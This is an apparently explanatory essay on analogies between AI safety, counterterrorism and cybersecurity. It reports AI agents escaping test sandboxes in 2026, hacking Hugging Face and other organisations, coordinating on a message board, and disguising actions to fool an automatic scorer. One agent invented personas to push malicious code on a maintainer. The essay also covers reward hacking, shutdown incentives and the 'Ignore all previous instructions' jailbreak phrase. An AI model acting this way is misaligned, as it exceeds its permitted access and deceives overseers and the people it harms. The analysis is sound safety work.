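# Analogies between AI safety and counterterrorism or cybersecurity: where they help and where they mislead

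## What is being compared, and how to test an analogy

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including harm that nobody intended. Much of it concerns events that have not happened yet, so writers on the subject draw comparisons with older fields with long experience of dangers that are hard to contain. Two of these are counterterrorism, the work of finding and stopping groups that use violence for political ends, and cybersecurity, the defence of computers against intruders and hostile software. Writers who think nobody could stop a dangerous AI point out that Osama bin Laden stayed hidden for almost ten years after September 2001, or that nobody has eradicated computer viruses. Those who disagree reply that police do break up terrorist cells, and that most people's computers work well enough on most days.

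Both writers apply a conclusion from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one, and often a remedy too, such as hunting down the leaders or installing a better scanner. Whether this is justified depends on what makes the familiar case hard or easy, and on whether the same cause is at work in an AI.

### Three things that are hard to get rid of

A terrorist group is the standard example of a non-state adversary, meaning an organised, hostile group that is not a government. It consists of people, whom it has to recruit, train and house, and each of them can be in only one place at a time. Police can arrest members, and a frightened or tired member can give up. Such groups often last because they have a safe haven, a place where the authorities will not, cannot or do not know to stop a hunted party from operating.

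Malware is software written to act against the interests of a computer's owner. Viruses and worms are malware that copies itself. A botnet is a group of infected computers commanded by one remote controller, and some botnets have come back after police and companies took them down. A typical virus is a few megabytes or less, and an ordinary computer can run it without the owner noticing.

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. A company trains the model by adjusting these numbers until the output is good, then stores them in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The file does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of specialised chips and feeds it text, from which the chips calculate a continuation. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools. An ordinary program reads the model's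 output, carries out the commands in it, such as opening a page, running code or sending a message, and feeds the results back in as new text. This loop can repeat many times without a person approving each step.

A copy is one set of weights, stored or running, together with the software needed to act. An operator can halt a running agent with one command, but the stored weights file remains. Deleting that file does not affect duplicates elsewhere. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, nobody knows how many duplicates exist.

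A rogue AI is an agent that acts outside the control of its developer and operator, whatever the cause. Someone may have stolen its weights, a user may have started it and lost track of it, or it may have copied its own weights to another machine.

| | Terrorist group | Virus or worm | Rogue AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | People, with money and weapons | A small program | Weights, usually a very large file, and the software that lets the model act |
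| How it multiplies | Recruitment and training, over months or years | Copying itself to the next vulnerable machine, often in seconds | Copying the weights to a machine that can run them, in minutes or hours |
| What it needs in order to act | Shelter, funds, willing members | Almost any computer of the right type | Chips with a great deal of memory, and electricity |
| What complete removal means | Death, arrest or resignation of every member | Cleaning every infected machine | Deleting every set of weights, including those in storage |

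"Stopping" a threat can mean containment, eradication or suppression. Containment means keeping a system or group within limits it has not yet left, for instance by running an untested agent on a machine with no internet connection. Eradication means removing every copy, member or infection after containment has failed. Suppression means keeping numbers and harm low without removing everything, which is how most societies deal with terrorism and malware. Nobody has ever eradicated malware, but that doesn't settle whether containment could have worked or whether suppression is good enough. Whether suppression would be good enough for a rogue AI depends on how much damage a single surviving copy could do, which we can't learn from computer viruses.

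### "Just switch it off"

The comparisons matter most when people ask why we couldn't just shut down a dangerous AI. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) describes "Can't we just switch it off?" as a common rebuke to fears about AI. Officials at the British foreign ministry put nearly the same question to Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, who wrote up his answer in *Can't we just unplug it?*. The question is sensible, because large models can't run without electricity, and the datacentres they run in have addresses, owners and electricity bills.

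A popular reply draws on the history of malware. The Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, ILOVEYOU brought down email systems in 2000, and Conficker, Stuxnet and WannaCry came later. According to this argument, unplugging infected machines achieved little because the malware was already copying itself elsewhere. An AI model is also a file, and people put new open-weight models on file-sharing networks as soon as they are released. Some malware hides in the operating system disguised as a normal file, and an AI might similarly disguise itself as a routine analytics job on a rented server. ILOVEYOU spread because people opened attachments despite being advised not to, and a persuasive AI might convince someone to restart it.

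Size is the obvious objection. The full version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, takes up several hundred gigabytes, so it would take hours to download on a household connection and would not fit on a typical laptop. The listed viruses also differ in how long they persisted. Administrators cleared the Morris worm within days, whereas Conficker was still present on some machines years after its release.

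Comparing an AI to a fugitive leads to a different answer, which doesn't depend on copying. A fugitive survives because someone shelters him or because the people looking for him can't search where he is. On this view, an AI would need only one datacentre whose owner refused to cooperate in order to survive.

*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an escaped AI that resembles both a virus and a fugitive, without mentioning either. Yudkowsky and Soares begin by saying that companies do not like to turn off a source of revenue. They write that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, the companies found reasons to dismiss each incident. They argue that an AI smarter than people would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could get out. By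 the time its operators noticed, it might have "begged refuge in the datacenter of some rogue state", or found a way to run much smaller copies of itself on stolen computers.

These claims need separate evidence. The claim that firms are slow to switch off a profitable product can be checked against what firms do. The rogue state's datacentre is a safe haven and the stolen computers are a botnet, so the older cases are relevant there. The incentive to hide is a claim about AI itself, and Hastings-Woodhouse defends something close to it with an argument that doesn't rely on viruses or any other analogy. An agent built to finish tasks will fail at them if someone turns it off, so staying on is useful for nearly any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

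Sourbut leaves motives aside and asks what makes anything at all hard to unplug. He comes up with six properties:

- rapidity: the system gains power too fast for anyone to react;
- imperceptibility: nobody notices its power, or the danger, until late (early warning can make up for slow reactions, as with a meteorite that astronomers spot in advance);
- robustness: there is no single point of failure, which is something software engineers aim for on purpose, to the point of planning for someone literally pulling out the power supply;
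- dependence: people have come to rely on the system, so that removing it hurts them and they resist;
- defence: it can hit back, or deter, with anything from weapons to propaganda to legal protection;
- expansionism: it replicates or grows.

According to Sourbut, enough of any one of them is sufficient. He notes that to stop things that replicate, people mostly have to remove or protect whatever the growth feeds on. If they can't, they wait for it to burn out, as with some wildfires, or learn to live with it, as with endemic diseases.

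The list is more useful than a bare comparison because it separates the causes, so a reader can check whether a given AI has each one. It also includes a cause that the security comparisons miss. Sourbut expects the earliest resistance to unplugging to come from dependence, including emotional attachment to AI systems. People don't depend on computer worms or grow attached to them. The nearest familiar case would be a bank that is too big to fail, which a person who thinks only of viruses and terrorists would have no reason to consider.

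### What an argument from analogy has to show

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the unfamiliar one the target. Paul Bartha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives the basic form of an argument by analogy: the source S resembles the target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and bad arguments can have this form as well as good ones.

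A good analogy depends on resemblances that are relevant to its conclusion, so counting resemblances is not enough to tell good analogies from terrible ones. Bartha borrows an example about swans and lines. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do the same. The psychologist Dedre Gentner builds part of this requirement into her definition. In *Analogy* (2025), she defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. A comparison between a piece of software and a germ can therefore be good even if the two look nothing alike.

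The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied useful labels in 1921. The positive analogy is the known similarities between the source and the target, and the negative analogy is the known differences. The neutral analogy is the features of the source that nobody has yet established whether the target shares. The feature Q that someone wants to infer about the target belongs to the neutral analogy.

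Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), set the two cases out in a table of two columns. Reading across gives the likenesses: the Earth orbits the sun and so does Mars. Reading down gives the connections within one case, such as whatever it is about the Earth's orbit that helps it support life. Hesse's main point was that the columns have to do the work. She asked for three things:

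1. The likenesses must include some that people can observe, and not just a shared mathematical form.
2. The connection inside the source must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target.
3. Nobody must have shown that the essential properties and causes of the source are missing from the target.

Hesse's example for the last requirement was heat. Physicists had successfully modelled heat as a fluid until they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. She thought this discovery meant the analogy was no longer valid.

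Bartha thinks she was on the right track but too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy without observable likenesses or causal connections. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that lightning too would be drawn to metal points, though he knew of no causal connection between those properties and this one. And a difference is essential only in relation to a particular conclusion. Bartha's own account, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), keeps two conditions. The first, "prior association", requires a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the feature being carried over. The second, "potential for generalization", requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means there can be no critical difference between the cases.

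The philosopher John Norton argues that every good analogy rests on particular facts about the two cases and that no general rule will ever replace those facts. Bartha (2020) concedes that there is no universal schema, but Hesse and Bartha do provide a procedure. The analyst lists the similarities, differences and unknowns, identifies what produces the conclusion in the source, and then checks whether the same thing is present in the target.

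### A worked example

Take this claim: viruses persist because many owners never clean their machines, so an AI would persist too.

A computer virus and a large AI model are both software, both can be copied without loss, and either might run on a machine without its owner's knowledge. But a virus takes up megabytes and uses almost none of its host's computing power, while a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive chips. The unknowns include how capable a model small enough for a home computer could become, whether an AI agent could earn or steal enough to pay for its own hardware, and whether governments would search for it harder than they search for ordinary malware.

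Owners leave viruses alone because an infection does them little harm. The machine still works, and strangers suffer the effects, such as spam or an attack on a website. Because a vast number of neglected machines can host the virus, some infections survive every clean-up. Persistence therefore depends on a great many possible hosts and on owners who have no reason to look. Both conditions are doubtful for a large running model. Far fewer machines can run it, and the owner of a rack of expensive chips has good reason to notice that someone else is using them, though owners don't always notice. In Bartha's terms, the analogy has an adequate prior association but lacks the potential for generalization.

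This shows only that the argument from careless owners fails to establish that an AI would persist; it might still do so. A stored copy needs disk space but no chips, and people often forget about files on disks, so neglect might well preserve the weights even where it could not keep an agent running. Somebody might also keep a copy on purpose. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a clever enough AI could run much smaller versions of itself on stolen computers, the difference in size shrinks and the argument from neglect applies again. The disagreement is then about how far a model can shrink before it loses the abilities that made it dangerous. We could settle that with experiments on models, but not by studying viruses more closely.

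### Suggesting a question and proving an answer

An analogy can be worth making even if it fails as a proof. Virus experts have long asked how many machines can host a program and who has a reason to clean them, and these are good questions to ask about AI, whatever the answers are. Bartha distinguishes using analogy to aid discovery from using it to support a conclusion, but admits that the two blur in practice. Franklin ended his list of twelve properties with "Let the experiment be made." Darwin thought that the likeness between breeding and natural selection made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree", but that this was enough to make it worth testing against a large number of facts.

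At the other extreme, engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. Nobody has written down equations that a terrorist cell and a rogue AI share, so the security comparisons are much closer to Darwin's. They can show that a worry is worth investigating, but the investigation still has to be done on AI systems.

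The modest use also carries a risk. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought atoms were like tuning forks and spent years looking for the regular patterns of musical overtones in the light atoms give off. Quantum theory eventually explained that light in an entirely different way. Physicists could at least see that this analogy had failed. Bartha worries more about misleading analogies that become entrenched because researchers keep producing data to fit them.

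### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

A loose comparison might also do harm even when nobody offers it as an argument, if its wording pushes people towards one remedy. Psychologists have tested this by describing crime as a beast to hunt down or a virus to guard against, images similar to those in the AI debate.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people what a city should do about an actual beast or an actual virus. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to trace its source and prevent its spread. Then 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. The statistics were the same, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Among the beast readers, 74% proposed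 enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus readers; the others favoured social reform. Only 3% identified the metaphor as an influence. In a second experiment, where the two versions differed by a single word, the figures were 71% and 54%.

The word seemed to matter only when it shaped how people read the rest of the report. When participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report with no metaphor, the difference disappeared (64% and 65%). A metaphor in the report's first sentence changed which side of the problem people chose to investigate further, but the same metaphor in the last sentence did not. The effect also persisted when people were given a list of policies. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), 42% of those who read the beast metaphor and 31% of those who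 read the virus metaphor ranked an enforcement policy first.

These studies had no neutral version to compare against. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added one that called crime "a problem". Its four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, found no effect of the metaphor. In the two experiments that measured opinion both before and after the text, people became keener on enforcement after reading about crime, whatever the wording.

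Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one policy on the list had changed. People rated neighbourhood watch schemes as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform by 2014. With that answer recoded, pooled data from the largest of the four experiments and a new one showed the effect again, at 34.0% against 29.6%. Under the old coding, the difference was reversed. A result that depends on recoding one answer is weak evidence, even when there is a good reason to recode it. Their second new experiment is better evidence because it offered only police patrols or school reform. In it, 61.0% of beast readers chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of virus readers. In 2011 the pair had reported that the metaphor made more difference than party allegiance, but in this experiment 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8%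 of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as wide as the metaphor's.

*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016), which had 115 participants, was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring found the effect on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, after leaving out answers that mixed both kinds of measure. When they followed the original procedure in full, the difference was not statistically significant.

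The broadest evidence comes from *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), which combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants in total. It left out the 2011 crime study because that study had no neutral version. On average, metaphorical presentations moved opinion by 0.11 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. Metaphorical words alone moved opinion by 0.04. The effect was 0.22 for presentations that used the logic of a comparison, with or without its vocabulary, such as covering an election as a military campaign.

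In *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies that people have used for AI, Matthijs Maas notes that law-and-order answers were in the majority under both metaphors in the 2011 figures, and that the virus metaphor only reduced that majority. None of these experiments was about AI, and applying them to it is itself an argument from analogy. If they do carry over, calling a rogue AI a virus once in passing should sway very few readers, while reasoning about it as a fugitive throughout a policy paper should sway rather more.

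## Is an AI system an adversary?

Terrorists and malware writers search for weak points in a defence, and when someone closes one, they look for another. Anyone who compares an AI to them assumes that the AI would do the same. Engineers distinguish hazards, such as a flood or a worn brake cable, which do harm without intent, from adversaries, which do harm and adapt to the defence.

### Why safety and security are different jobs

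Engineers can use old records to estimate how often a river reaches each level, and the estimate still holds after a town raises its flood wall, because the wall doesn't make the river rise higher. The protection from separate safeguards also multiplies. If two valves each fail one time in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both fail together about one time in ten thousand. Neither calculation works for a burglar, because he can watch the building and choose a night when both alarms are off.

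Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), expresses the difference in logic. A bridge engineer has to find one design *d* that works:

∃*d*: *d* stands up

A security engineer has to find a design that survives every attack *a* that an opponent could think of:

∃*d* ∀*a*: *d* withstands *a*

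Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Logicians rank the second kind of statement as more complex than the first. Arbital uses this ranking only as a metaphor. In practice, a hundred failed attacks on a design are some evidence that the next one will fail, but they do not guarantee it. Most bridges that competent engineers design in good faith stand up, but most new encryption schemes turn out to be breakable. Cryptographers therefore presume that a new scheme is broken until other experts have attacked it for years without success.

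### The case for a "security mindset"

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes the security mindset as thinking about how things can be made to fail. Arbital's article holds that people who design advanced AI need much the same habit, for reasons that go roughly like this:

1. A powerful AI searches for whatever scores highest on the objective its designers gave it.
2. Designers who expect good behaviour from an objective are therefore claiming that every other possible behaviour scores lower. That is a "for every" claim, like the security engineer's.
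3. People are bad at finding the flaws in their own designs.
4. So designers should presume that each new safety scheme fails, let outsiders attack it, and treat even a freakish failure as a sign that the design is wrong.
5. No defence is likely to hold against an opponent far cleverer than the defenders, so the first line of defence has to be an AI that doesn't want to do harm.

The standard example for the first two steps is AIXI, a mathematical model of a general intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI acts to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the signal and use it to train the system. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would score higher by seizing control of the signal. This behaviour follows from the objective as written and involves neither malice nor malfunction.

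For the third step, Arbital cites Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would be drawn to science and art. Such an AI could earn far more reward by setting up devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. The article suggests that Schmidhuber may not have searched very hard for an option that would undermine his idea.

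The fourth step, the presumption of failure, also has support from spacecraft engineering, where there is no adversary. If NASA's programmers found that a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, they would fix it, however unlikely the event. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such standards at about $30 million a year for one program of 400,000 lines, which has 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional code. NASA works this way because a failed mission is very expensive and nobody can repair a probe after launch. The presumption of failure can therefore be good advice for AI even if the AI is only a hazard rather than an adversary.

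AI design diverges from computer security at the fifth step, because a developer has some say in what an AI pursues, whereas a bank cannot decide what burglars want. Arbital's article says that locking an AI in a bunker might be a sensible extra precaution, but its main advice is to avoid creating an opponent at all.

Experience from ordinary software supports parts of this. *Security Mindset*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is by a practitioner who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since September 2000. One organisation repeatedly failed the practitioner's yearly test on the same flaw, because its developers filtered out the reported attack without correcting the underlying mistake. After years of trying to eliminate whole classes of flaws, the practitioner had scalable solutions for only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. The most reliable predictor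 of how many security defects an organisation had was whether its leaders rewarded people for preventing them. Leaders often had little reason to do so. For example, the retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, and its share price soon recovered.

The point about leaders applies to AI companies whether or not an AI turns out to be an adversary. The practitioner's central claim, that a system will show any failure its makers did not deliberately design against, needs more care. In software this tends to come true because somebody is looking for the failure, and the practitioner concedes that a lucky developer might never trigger it. To apply the claim to AI, we therefore need to know whether anything is looking for such failures.

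### Does anything search for the flaws?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks there is usually no adversary while a model is being built. Developers train a model by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's score. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023), he argues that this procedure is not an intelligence working against the developer. A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to whatever gets through. But a training method that gives an AI humane values 99% of the time is close to a solution, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it.

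If a filter stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and can then repeat the attempt that worked. A developer who trains one model with a method that works 99% of the time has a 1% chance of failure. That may still be far too high if failure would be catastrophic, but it's a kind of risk engineers are familiar with from hazards.

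Pope adds that machine learning tolerates changes that would wreck a rocket or a cipher, so he doubts that intuitions from rocketry or cryptography apply to it. He thinks a parenting book based on the security mindset would be terrible. He also thinks perfect robustness is the wrong standard, because torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, and we don't conclude that everyone is immoral. He would instead judge a person or an AI by whether they avoid situations that would break their values.

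Pope concedes that a bad enough failure of training would produce a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, and that this AI would be an adversary. Security thinking would apply from then on. But he argues that this possible future AI cannot sabotage today's training. He and Yudkowsky both want to avoid creating it, but they disagree about how hard that is.

The usual reply is that developers must choose the objective and the data before they know what kind of AI will result. If most choices lead to a misaligned AI, developers need a security engineer's suspicion at the very stage Pope calls safe. In the comments below Arbital's article, a critic objected that this combines two separate worries: that an AI will pursue its stated objective too well, and that training for one objective will produce an AI that pursues a different one. The critic found the security comparison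 persuasive only for the first. The answer was that an advanced AI of the second kind might deliberately pass for the intended one and so hide its flaws from testers. Williams-King and colleagues point to a precedent in malware, which often checks whether it is running on an analyst's test machine and behaves harmlessly if so.

Most of the paper by Williams-King and colleagues is about users who trick chatbots, opponents whose existence nobody disputes. Developers usually give a model extra training after its main training so that it refuses harmful requests. Users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals, and developers patch them one at a time. The paper likens this to the cat-and-mouse game between hackers and software companies. Typing "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode the operator's instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. Users also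 got some requests past the refusals by encoding them or translating them into another language. Building a new defence takes a great deal of work, while creating a new jailbreak takes almost none, so defenders who only react will keep losing. Software companies had a similar problem with memory errors, which still make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The lasting remedy was to switch to programming languages that make such errors nearly impossible.

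The security analogy works well for jailbreaking because the opponent is a person who studies the defence and tries something else. Pope agrees that these users are adversaries, but notes that ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself. The history of jailbreaks therefore shows that AI systems face human adversaries, but it is much weaker evidence that the systems are adversaries themselves.

OpenAI's training records complicate Pope's view. His advice for preventing bad habits in an AI is not to reward it for bad actions, which he admits is difficult. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 break-in describes how the company rewarded bad actions by mistake. One training task told an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original and copied it, and the automatic grader rewarded the result. Such cheating became more common over the training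 runs that led to the break-in. OpenAI had patched most of the cheats it had noticed, but the ones it hadn't noticed were still possible.

Gradient descent had no plan in any of this, but a process can adapt to a defence without one. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the drug kills the susceptible ones. Pope's 99% comparison assumes that training doesn't undermine a safety method, and that assumption is weakest where getting around the method brings a model more reward than complying with it.

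### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no connection to the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

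The first signs came on 8 May, when an agent in training could not open the files its task required and tried without success to reach the internet. On 12 May another agent left a note on an internal server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around the same time an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden access.

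On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the internal server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. The next day staff found the unauthorised accounts, took the server offline and began closing the routes they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

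The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of the company's production "workers", the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrator-level access in several parts of the system. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Its security team detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. The company contacted the FBI, as it would after an attack by strangers, and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected its data.

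On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, this time over activity in its own systems, where agents were still extending their access. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

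The clean-up took longer, even though OpenAI was searching its own machines. On 20 July staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every job using that family of research models, and it locked their weights away. Staff then found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July, nine days after the link with Hugging Face.

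Nearly eight weeks passed between the first internet access in May and the alarm on 19 July. OpenAI now says that if a monitor had been reading the models' written reasoning, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI traces the conduct to cheating. Its first statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and said they had broken in to get the solutions (OpenAI, 2026). No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

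*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a slightly different account of the motive. It reports on six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as success, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any code they had not earned. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

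About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A few handed out assignments, and others acted as recruiters. When an agent had little time left, the recruiters pressed it to sacrifice its own task for experiments that would help the rest. In their reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway. Agents disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Wherever the investigators found a stated reason for tampering, it was to fool the scorer rather than a human reader.

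Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. This weakens the inquiry because, although they did not catch the model lying, they aren't confident that they would have.

OpenAI's report blames flawed tasks and flawed training, and it also says that the agents showed "behaviors observed in coordinated attacks by traditional threat actors". Both can be true, because the first explains why the agents started and the second describes what they did when something stood in their way. The best evidence on the second point is what happened after OpenAI closed the known routes on 5 and 6 July. Early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed, but by 8 July agents had found another way, whereas a passive hazard such as a flood would have stayed contained.

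### The other cases of summer 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and found three incidents within a day. In six runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

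These cases look much more like accidents. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests, had left the connection open. Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company but broke into real ones. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

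A model's false belief that its target isn't real can excuse an attack only while the model holds that belief, so it excuses some of the runs better than others. An internal research model attacked one company, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before the registry removed it. The model had noted early in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and carried on.

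Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a case nearly identical to one of these. In another of Irregular's tests, OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. Two developers' models made the same error in tests from the same supplier, so the tests are a likely cause.

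By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately allowed internet access, so its incident involved no escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in all against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The behaviour began on 25 July. An alarm exposed it on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

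In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Faulty instructions made some runs look impossible to solve honestly, but agents also behaved this way in runs where they had what they needed.

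Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, counted at least four disclosures of such escapes in a month. All of them came from hacking tests with safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

### Outside attacker, insider or accident

The agent that rewrote its posts had no grievance against anyone on the software project, but other people stood in the way of its task, and it changed its approach when one of them publicly challenged its code. That makes it an adversary to a defender, for whom an adversary is anything whose search adapts to the defence, even without hatred or a long-term plan. By this test, the agents at OpenAI and AISI were adversaries for as long as their runs lasted. In most of Anthropic's runs, the models don't clearly qualify, because they mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

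| | Outside attacker | Insider | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fits | Hugging Face faced an intruder that used stolen credentials and kept trying new methods | The testers had started the agents themselves and given them their tools | Impossible tasks and wrong settings set the agents off |
| What does not fit | The agents wanted a passing mark, and different instructions made break-ins much rarer | Employees seldom join a plot by the hundred within hours | Agents found a new way out after OpenAI closed the old ones |
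| What it recommends | Stronger barriers and faster detection | Less access and closer supervision | Solvable tasks and careful checks of the set-up |

The case for treating the agents as outside attackers is weaker than it looks from Hugging Face's side. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its paying customers get, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary results, attempts to compromise outside systems fell by more than 99%. An outside attacker would have no reason to follow such instructions. Still, ExploitGym's original instructions had already limited each agent to one specified flaw, and the agents worked hard to get around that limit. Instructions can make such conduct rare, but they can't be relied on to prevent it.

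An insider harms an organisation by using access that the organisation provided. This is the closest analogy for OpenAI's position, and it explains the delays. Hugging Face saw an intruder in its systems and had shut it out within about two and a half days. OpenAI had an alarm on 27 June but did not understand what was happening until 20 July. An insider's misconduct is hard to spot because it looks like work, and these agents' work was hacking. The staff who investigated the June alarm correctly traced it to a hacking test, which made the activity seem acceptable.

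Unlike an employer, OpenAI could also read the agents' reasoning, stop every one of them, and run the same model again under different instructions to see what changed. But an employer with one dishonest clerk can usually count on the others. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Banks require two signatures on a large payment because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest at the same time. Two copies of one model have the same training and similar inclinations, so a second copy's approval adds far less protection than a second person's signature.

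## Deterrence, leadership and bargaining

Police can seldom arrest a whole terrorist group at once. Much of counterterrorism therefore works on the members who are still free, by changing what they expect, whom they trust or what they would settle for. It has six main things to act on:

- fear of punishment: members who expect prison or death may leave, and others may never join;
- belief that attacks will fail: people lose interest in a target they don't expect to hit;
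- leaders: the rest may not know how to carry on without the person who plans and inspires;
- trust between members: one suspected informer can stop a group from talking among themselves;
- recruits: a group that loses public sympathy struggles to replace the members it loses;
- political demands: members may stop fighting if they can get some of what they want in another way.

Governments also cut off a group's money, which works whatever its members think or feel. Each of the six levers above depends on some fact about people, so it works on an AI agent only if something in the agent plays the same role.

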